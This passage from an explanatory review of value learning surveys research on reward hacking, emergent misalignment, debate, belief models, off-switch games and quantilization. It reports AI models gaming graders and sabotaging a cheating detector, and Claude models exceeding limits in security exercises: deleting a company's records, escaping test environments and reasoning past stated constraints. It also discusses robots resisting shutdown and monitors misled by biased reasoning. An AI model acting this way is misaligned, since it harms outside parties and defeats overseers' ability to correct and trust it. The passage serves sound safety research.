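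One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, resembles a human model. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different kinds of cases, based partly on how confident the teacher is and whether the strong model agrees, and then corrects the labels before the student trains on them. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own judgments well enough, because they had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B.

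The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and learn their PGR, which the scoring program calculated from correct labels. They sometimes exploited this, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest. With a superhuman system, nobody could calculate a PGR or use it to choose a method where no person knows the right answers. It is also unclear how well a very small language model stands in for a person. Its mistakes may come mostly from ignorance, while people can be misled by a convincing appearance, and a strong model may overcome one kind of error more easily than the other.

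### Crediting feedback to what people believed

Lang and Forré take a more direct approach. If an evaluator praises a robot for grasping a ball it never touched, the praise is good evidence that the evaluator likes grasping, but no evidence that they like seeing a hand in front of a ball. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs could correctly attribute the praise to the apparent grasp.

To make this precise, they describe each behaviour $\xi$ by a list of features. Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how much of feature $i$ the behaviour really contains, and $R_i$ how much the evaluator values that feature. The true value of the behaviour is

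$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i.$$

An evaluator who sees $o$ instead gives the score

$$G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i(o)$ is how much of feature $i$ they believe is present. A belief model consists of the features, the two functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and any restrictions on what the evaluator might value. If the learner knows the belief model, it can try to solve the second equation for $R$ and use the result in the first.

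In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator gives a computer program 2 points if it works and takes off 5 if it has a security hole.

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 2 |
| B | Works, has a hidden hole | Works | 2 |
| C | Works, has an obvious hole | Works, has a hole | −3 |

From A and B alone, an ordinary learner infers that security holes don't matter, because a program with a hole got the same score as one without. A learner with the right belief model accounts for the evaluator missing the hole in B, so it remains uncertain how much holes matter. From program C, it infers that a hole lowers a program's value by 5 points, so B's true value is −3, although the evaluator gave it 2. The ordinary learner treats B and C as equivalent programs with conflicting scores, so its best fit is that a hole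 lowers value by only 2.5 points.

Lang and Forré proved a general condition under which this works. Some changes to $R$ would not affect any score the evaluator gives. If none of these changes affects the true value of any behaviour either, the learner can recover the true values, and Lang and Forré call the belief model complete. This holds whenever the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists, each of which the evaluator believes in for some observation. Program B passes this test because its real features are exactly what the evaluator believes about C.

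Evaluators don't have to judge every behaviour correctly, but they do have to recognize each kind of problem in at least some cases. This requirement is much weaker than ordinary RLHF's, which gives some reason for optimism about supervising more capable systems. But if an AI can cause a kind of harm that people never recognize, their scores contain no information about how much they would mind it, and better inference can't recover that information.

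### When an inexact belief model is enough

Nobody can write down exactly which features a person thinks in, or what they believe about every behaviour. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model would give the same answer. They say one model *covers* another if, for every reward the second allows, the first allows a reward that gives every behaviour the same true value and every observation the same score.

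Suppose the evaluator of the programs thinks only in terms of "works" and "has a hole", and dislikes all holes equally. The learner's model distinguishes holes that let an intruder read a database from holes that let an intruder crash the program. This doesn't match how the evaluator thinks, but the model can still express anything the evaluator might value. For example, it can represent the equal dislike of all holes by giving both kinds a value of −5.

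Lang and Forré proved that a belief model is good enough if it is complete and covers the true one. Any reward in the model that reproduces all the evaluator's scores gives the true value of every behaviour, even though the learner never identifies which features the evaluator uses.

Extra detail has a drawback, however, because a covering model leaves at least as much undetermined as the true one. If program C has a database hole, a learner using the detailed model can't infer from the program's score how much the evaluator dislikes crash holes. The learner needs either an example in which the evaluator notices a crash hole or prior knowledge that the evaluator dislikes both kinds equally.

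Lang and Forré give an example where prior knowledge is enough to recover the true reward. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button only when directly over it. The evaluator watches from below and can't see which row anything is in. A belief model that gives every arrangement its own value can't recover the true reward unless the learner also assumes that arrangements differing only by a rotation or reflection have equal value.

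Covering allows a belief model to be too detailed, but not to be wrong about what people noticed. Suppose the learner has only programs A and B, and assumes that the evaluator noticed the hole in B to a degree of 0.1, when in fact they missed it completely. If $w$ is the value of working and $h$ the value of a hole, the learner solves

$$w = 2, \qquad w + 0.1\,h = 2,$$

and concludes that $h = 0$. A small error about the evaluator's beliefs has turned an unanswered question into a confident wrong answer. With program C as well, the same error does little harm, because C gives much stronger evidence about $h$. How much accuracy a belief model needs therefore depends on how often evaluators clearly recognize the problem.

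### From theory to a working system

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model by using a capable language model's internal activity as the list of features. Other research has found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in this activity, so the language model's features may well cover a person's. Developers would need two versions of the features, one representing what an AI did and the other what an evaluator would believe it did. They would fit a reward to the evaluator's scores using the second version, then apply the same reward to the first.

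Making the second version miss what people miss is hard. If evaluators lack some information, developers can show the model only what the evaluators saw. If evaluators see everything but don't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. The method depends on the model's internal activity, which can still represent the truth when the model imitates a person's mistaken answer.

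Nobody had tested the proposal when Lang and Forré published it. Their theorems assume that the learner knows the evaluator's exact scores and that values add up feature by feature. In practice, developers mostly collect comparisons, which determine the scores only up to a constant, and that uncertainty could distort the result when the method moves from believed to real features. The theorems also cover only belief models that fit exactly. Lang and colleagues had earlier proved a result about slightly wrong belief models, but those models had to assign a probability to every possible course of events, which is unrealistic for people. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of covering to future work and suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the researchers know.

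### Does AI help make evaluators more accurate?

Developers can try to prevent evaluators' mistakes, rather than model them, by giving evaluators AI assistance. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test so far, because it begins with people who share a false belief. The researchers wrote true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each, one arguing for the true statement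 and the other for the false one. The five experiments included 507 human judgments.

| Help given to human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for an answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate were statistically significant, unlike the change with a single adviser. The debate result is direct evidence that AI assistance can reduce a systematic error in human judgment. But judges who chose between two statements after a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, which is a poor basis for training a powerful system. Their accuracy on a related statement that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily have been chance.

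Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, but the fall wasn't statistically significant. Larger groups of AI judges didn't do significantly better. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In more diverse groups, the reverse was true.

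Other studies are less encouraging about human judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which structured AI assistance gave people no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. In the second experiment, participants were more committed and could search the internet freely. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement. According to Carro and colleagues, debate has helped judges when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but otherwise it hasn't consistently beaten having judges answer directly.

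AI assistance can also make evaluators' mistakes more alike. In a very small trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four people rate a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The new ratings agree more closely, but the trial doesn't show that they are more accurate. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it. If every evaluator relies on the same assistant, their errors may no longer average out.

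Carro and colleagues also tested debaters that hadn't trained against the judges. Training could change the result in either direction. They cite one 2026 study in which debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary training on AI feedback did. In another, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

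A decisive experiment would therefore train AIs on the judgments of people who had AI help. Researchers would choose questions that people tend to get wrong in the same way and whose answers the researchers can verify independently. They would randomly assign evaluators to work alone, with one AI adviser or with two debating AIs, and give everyone the same amount of time. They would train a separate AI on each group's judgments, then repeat the process with increasingly capable AIs. The advisers and debaters would have to be no more reliable than the AI being trained, because developers supervising the world's most capable AI would have no better one to help them.

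The main result would be the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. If this share rose with the AI's capability for people working alone but stayed low for people with assistance, that would be strong evidence that assistance can help people judge more capable AI. The researchers would also record how often two evaluators approve the same wrong answer. If assistance made evaluators agree more without making them more accurate, it would be replacing their separate mistakes with shared ones.

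## Does narrow learning stay narrow?

People become worse judges as an AI's work gets harder to follow, but some tasks don't need a human judge. If a computer can check the result, evaluators' mistakes can't get into the reward. Such tasks should suit narrow value learning best.

### Tasks that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed logical rules. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification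 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), far sooner than anyone could have read it. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. OpenAI also wrote out its results fully in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

A checker like this can withstand very strong optimization. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at a hard proof and one is valid. The checker accepts only that one. A human referee who wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand would accept about ten bad ones along with the good one, so about 91% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. On a harder problem, with more failed attempts for each valid proof, that share would rise. The checker would still accept only valid proofs, unless it had a bug that the system could find.

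People still have to choose the problem and state it correctly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that included writing a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Leaving out this exception would make the statement false. A system could then disprove it by citing the zero at −2, and Lean would accept the disproof, but nobody would have learned anything about prime numbers. Mathematicians therefore have to check that the statement and its definitions mean what they intend. This takes far less work than reading the proof, and the work doesn't grow as proofs get longer.

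Alpöge set the problem and also reports guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's comment in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Proof search fits Shah's definition of narrow value learning well, because it produces the behaviour people want in one domain, with no guarantee about other domains. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's version, in which the AI learns people's subgoals, because the mathematician writes the goal down. It also doesn't show that a powerful system can do without knowledge of people, since Claude learned a great deal about people in pretraining and only the check on its proofs works without that knowledge.

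Most tasks have no check this complete. Software tests, for example, try a program on a few cases, so a program can pass them without doing its job. Some programs have passed by ending the test early in a way that the testing software records as success. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. A system that cheats on programming tests is a nuisance, but under the narrow view, the damage should stay within programming.

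### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gave an early reason to doubt that narrow learning stays narrow. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it recommended dangerous acts to a bored user, and in others it proposed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

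Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples users asked for the code to use in teaching a computer security class. This model showed almost no misalignment, so the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect also depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which was harming users in one dataset and helping a teacher in the other.

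More examples of the same kind wouldn't keep the lesson narrow, as a rough calculation shows. The training data fit two descriptions of the assistant, one in which it never cares about users and one in which it cares about them except when writing code. Suppose pretraining made the first nine times as plausible, because people who harm others in one way often do so in other ways. Both descriptions predict all 6,000 examples equally well, so the first is still nine times as plausible after training, and only examples from outside programming could change that ratio.

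*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports the same effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

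These experiments used deliberately harmful data, which no careful developer would choose. A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 came closer to ordinary training. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes the researchers' account of their method. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic had used for reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and fake good behaviour. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant on the project itself, about 12% of the time it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

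Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training with RLHF, using chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled the chats evaluators had seen, but it remained misaligned when it used software tools.

Three remedies did work: preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With this instruction the model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, the model learned the same behaviour, but in a context where it wasn't betraying anybody.

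The hints are an important limitation, since the study doesn't show how often models would discover such cheats and go wrong in normal training. Anthropic later knowingly trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that were open to cheating. Anthropic reports that this variant attacked an outside company's systems in 38% of runs of a simulated security test, while eight of its production models never did. But the variant appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or gave no reward for misbehaving. So it seems to have learned to do whatever earns a high score, and the misbehaviour spread to situations where it could earn one.

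OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, which may be a reward model or a monitor, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI notes that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. A reward-seeking model may understand its grader very well, so making its human model more accurate wouldn't necessarily change what it aims for.

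Narrow training can also have good effects outside its domain. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice made it far less likely to blackmail or sabotage.

This evidence is a serious problem for Shah's version as a way to make AI safe. Shah never expected a narrow learner's good behaviour to carry over to new circumstances, but a developer might still hope that training in one domain would leave behaviour elsewhere unchanged. The evidence bears less directly on Christiano's version, because users who ask for code want code that is safe to run, and a system that had learned this subgoal would not have supplied flawed code. The more serious problem for Christiano's version is that a reasonable-looking reward, such as one for passing a program's tests, can teach a subgoal that nobody has.

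### Tasks pursued past their limits

A system can also do harm while working on its assigned task. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to find hidden data on a practice network. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

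The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and caused real harm, including one case in which a model deleted a company's records. They pursued no goal except solving the exercise, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so such behaviour was rare in the settings it had recorded.

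In another set of tests, the internet connection was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of tests, the models ran without the security safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

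Milder cases occurred outside security work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around fees, access controls and limits on its own tools, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so we can't estimate how common such incidents are. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic says its alignment training isn't yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

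Someone who gives a model a narrow task, such as "find the hidden data", also wants it to leave strangers' computers alone, not spend other people's money and stop if the task turns out to be impossible. Nobody lists all these expectations, just as no employment contract lists everything a worker must not do. A system that pursues a narrow task very persistently therefore needs a fairly broad sense of what people would object to. The incidents would count against narrow learning most clearly if the models had lacked that sense.

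### Did the models misunderstand what people wanted?

One model, Claude Opus 4.7, apparently did misunderstand. It recognized that its target was a real company, but the company's name was similar to the fictional target's, and the model assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better information about people's wishes would have helped in this case.

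Information helped much less with Claude Mythos 5. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual results from the run without the rest of the task, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence reasonably well, but did so less accurately when the correct interpretation would have gotten in the way of finishing the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

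Anthropic mentions a similar case from a business simulation, in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A better human model would have added little, because Claude could already identify what people object to.

In a small share of Mythos 5's training tasks on mock websites, a fault made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes tried to finish anyway, for instance by guessing passwords, and reasoned that this was fine because the site wasn't real. It was right about the site, but a habit of assuming that unfamiliar surroundings are simulated could do a lot of harm on the real internet. Anthropic found this pattern in only about 0.025% of training episodes, and it became less common as training went on.

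Anthropic found no single root cause, but suspects reward hacking is the main reason some models break out of their test environments more than others. In August 2026 it had also blamed the incidents on poor operational security, biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models understood people badly, and better evidence that training can lead a model to prioritize finishing a task over limits it can recognize.

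To compare models, Anthropic built an imitation of the security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. It also built ordinary coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without trying to get past the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Runs of the security exercise with a severely harmful action | Runs of the coding tasks with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
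| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models did better on both tests, and the coding results show that the problem extends beyond security work. The absolute rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour in impossible tasks. In every harmful run of the security exercise, the model also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

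### Wider feedback, questions and explicit limits

Defenders of narrow learning can answer that preventing such failures doesn't require teaching an AI everything people value. Developers can collect feedback on a wider range of situations, have the AI ask when it is unsure, and state the limits explicitly.

The best evidence is for wider feedback. Anthropic made some existing training tasks impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. To test the effect, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on more of these tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in twelve test scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The model had learned something about when to stop without anyone having to give it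 a full account of human values.

Feedback from AI monitors needs care, however, because biased reasoning can also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

Asking the user would have helped in several of these cases, since a person could have said that the target was out of bounds. But developers have a reason to train models not to ask. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early versions of the impossible tasks. The other was trained without them and was penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the impossible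 tasks was a mistake. The employees were probably right about the work they did with the model, but that work didn't include an impossible task with an open internet connection.

Explicit limits should help when a model has misread its instructions, as Opus 4.7 apparently did, but they are less reliable when a model looks for ways around them. The imitation exercise stated its limits, and Mythos 5 still took a severely harmful action in most runs. In one test, a model argued that publishing a harmful package in a public software registry wasn't really attacking the registry. In 42% of the milder cases of biased reasoning that Anthropic flagged in Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken a constraint. In 13%, it found a loophole. A written rule can't cover every such argument, so the system has to care about the rule's purpose.

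Christiano's version can accommodate much of this. People already want their assistants to respect other people's property and to admit when a task is impossible. These are ordinary subgoals, and a system that broke into a stranger's computer had failed to learn them. But they are much broader than the task, so a developer has to teach them even to a system that will only do security exercises.

Shah's version faces a more basic problem, because it depends on the system staying in the domain where developers have checked its behaviour. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, a configuration error had connected the models to the world outside that domain, and in the British tests the connection was deliberate. An agent with a browser can leave its domain in one step. Shah might fairly reply that narrow learning was never meant to ensure good behaviour outside the domain,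 but then something else has to keep the system inside it. For a program that only writes proofs for Lean to check, having no internet connection can be enough.

Researchers could test how far limits carry over by training a model to respect them in, for example, ten kinds of work, then testing it in an eleventh. Christiano's version would have strong support if violations in the untrained kind of work fell close to zero as the number of trained kinds grew, and stayed there as models became more capable. If the model committed new violations in every new kind of work until it was trained on that kind, developers would have to anticipate each one, and a general assistant would need something closer to ambitious value learning. The best support for Shah's version would be evidence that training in one domain leaves behaviour in the others unchanged, but the experiments on flawed code and reward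 hacking already contradict this for some kinds of training.

The same test should also check whether the model can predict people's objections. Before each task, researchers would describe the situation to a separate copy of the model that gets no reward for finishing the task, and ask it whether the people affected would object. If the copy answered incorrectly, the model needs more information about people. If the copy answered correctly and the working model did the task anyway, more information about people's wishes won't help, and developers would have to change what the training rewards.

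## Can a system allow for the errors in its human model?

Developers can improve a human model but can't make it exact, so they could design systems that do little harm when the model is wrong. Such a system might stay uncertain about what people want and let them overrule it, optimize less strongly, discount high scores backed by little evidence, or rely on weaker assumptions about people.

### Letting people overrule the system

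In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn about the reward from what the person does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small game of this kind to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

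Suppose a robot is deciding whether to delete some of Omar's old files. Deleting them is worth 10 to him if they are junk and −20 if he needs them, and switching off is worth 0. The table shows the average reward the robot expects from deleting the files immediately and from asking Omar.

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the files are junk | Delete without asking | Ask, if Omar never errs | Ask, if Omar errs 10% of the time |
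|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than acting or switching off. It is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure it should delete the files gains a little by asking, because Omar stops it only when deleting them would be a mistake.

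If the robot expects Omar to make mistakes, whether it asks him depends on its estimate of how often he errs. The 70% robot asks as long as it estimates that Omar errs less than about 46% of the time, but the 99% robot asks only if its estimate is below 2%. If Omar never errs but the 99% robot estimates that he errs 10% of the time, it will delete the files without asking. A robot should sometimes override people, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. But the robot needs a good human model to tell Omar from the toddler.

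*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot must be uncertain to defer to people who make mistakes. The 99% robot shows that some uncertainty may not be enough. Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that, in their game, the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work in which private information leads even aligned systems to resist shutdown.

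### When the robot's model is wrong

A real robot would have to learn about the reward from what people tell it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the reward from them, and then either obeys or takes the action it estimates is better. If its model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, this robot earns more reward on average than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

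Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model of what the person might care about. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, and it eventually gained the full benefit of acting on its own judgment.

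Suppose Omar tells a robot not to vacuum in the morning because his neighbour works nights. If the robot's model covers only cleanliness and electricity costs, the order looks like a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that such a robot follows an order only if some reward in its model could make that order best. They recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. Similarly, Lang and Forré's belief models can include extra detail but must not leave out possibilities.

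A wrong estimate of the person's reliability, $\beta$, does no harm if the robot acts on whichever reward best explains the person's orders. The same error can change the actions of a robot that also weighs the orders against its initial beliefs, although that robot would do best if its model were correct.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

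*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming error can defeat this kind of safeguard. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has flipped a sign, which makes the robot treat the −50 as 54. Since 2 and 54 are both better than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if ordered to shut down.

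This reduces the result by 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. The faulty robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theory requires, but the possibilities it considers don't include the true one.

Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders fixes this example. The person orders the safe action, shuts the robot down if it disobeys, and earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Carey considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes a working robot shut down too. A reward that exactly offsets the robot's expected loss leaves it indifferent, and then any tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, will change the robot's choice.

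Carey also objects to the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It watches the person choose the good action every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the test. Afterwards it always takes the bad one, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot may never shut down again.

A defender of assistance games could reply that a broad enough set of possible rewards would include the true one. Carey answers that nobody can compute with every possible reward and every possible world, so designers will use approximations that may contain errors. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but leaves open how to build it.

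Another possible reply is to train the system to defer, so that its deference doesn't depend on a calculation about the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference stable. This would avoid Carey's sign error, but the deference would have to carry over to situations outside training. Claude's behaviour in security exercises shows that respect for limits doesn't always carry over.

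Assistance games also assume that people have a reward to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If some of a person's values can't be compared, more observation won't reveal how to trade one against another. Assistance games are at least becoming practical to solve. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps players in Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

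### Optimizing less

A system that searches less hard for high-scoring actions is less likely to find the ones its reward overrates most. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, developed this idea into a method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a trusted base policy, such as one that imitates people. It ranks actions by learned reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's choices, and picks among them at random, in the same proportions as the base policy.

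This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ causes, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.0001. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$, or one disaster in 100 decisions. This bound holds however wrong the learned reward is, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action might cause a disaster every time.

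A KL penalty doesn't give the same protection. A high enough score can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 50%, whereas a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can raise it to at most one in 10,000. Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

The bound limits how far a quantilizer can improve on the base policy. Suppose people come up with an excellent reactor design only once in a million attempts. A quantilizer would choose mostly from such designs only if $q$ were about one in a million. The bound on harm would then be 100, which rules nothing out because a disaster counts as only 1. Quantilization therefore suits tasks where a very good human answer is enough, and it offers little protection when the system has to do much better than people.

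The bound also applies to only a single choice. If a system quantilizes five successive choices with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. This matters if a disaster requires several unusual steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but relies on an assumption about the independence of costs.

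The human model in a quantilizer only has to predict what people do, not explain what they want, and developers can check its predictions. But the guarantee depends on how rarely the base policy does harm, and a few thousand demonstrations can't establish that a disaster happens only once in 10,000 decisions. *Embedded Agency* also warns that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base policy almost never does.

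Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined another condition, that the reward errs mostly by leaving out harms. If it can also leave out large benefits, these harms and benefits may cancel out in the base policy's average. A quantilizer could then select the harmful actions and not the beneficial ones, with no limit on the loss.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and a system that fully optimized this reward fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than full optimization in all three tasks. But they clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, where the theory gave no guarantee. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball task where the theory did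 give a guarantee.

Similar methods have had mixed results in newer systems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system chose randomly among 75 candidates, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This reduced reward hacking only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

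### Distrusting uncertain scores

A pessimistic system lowers an answer's score when it has little evidence for that score. Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula for the adjusted score:

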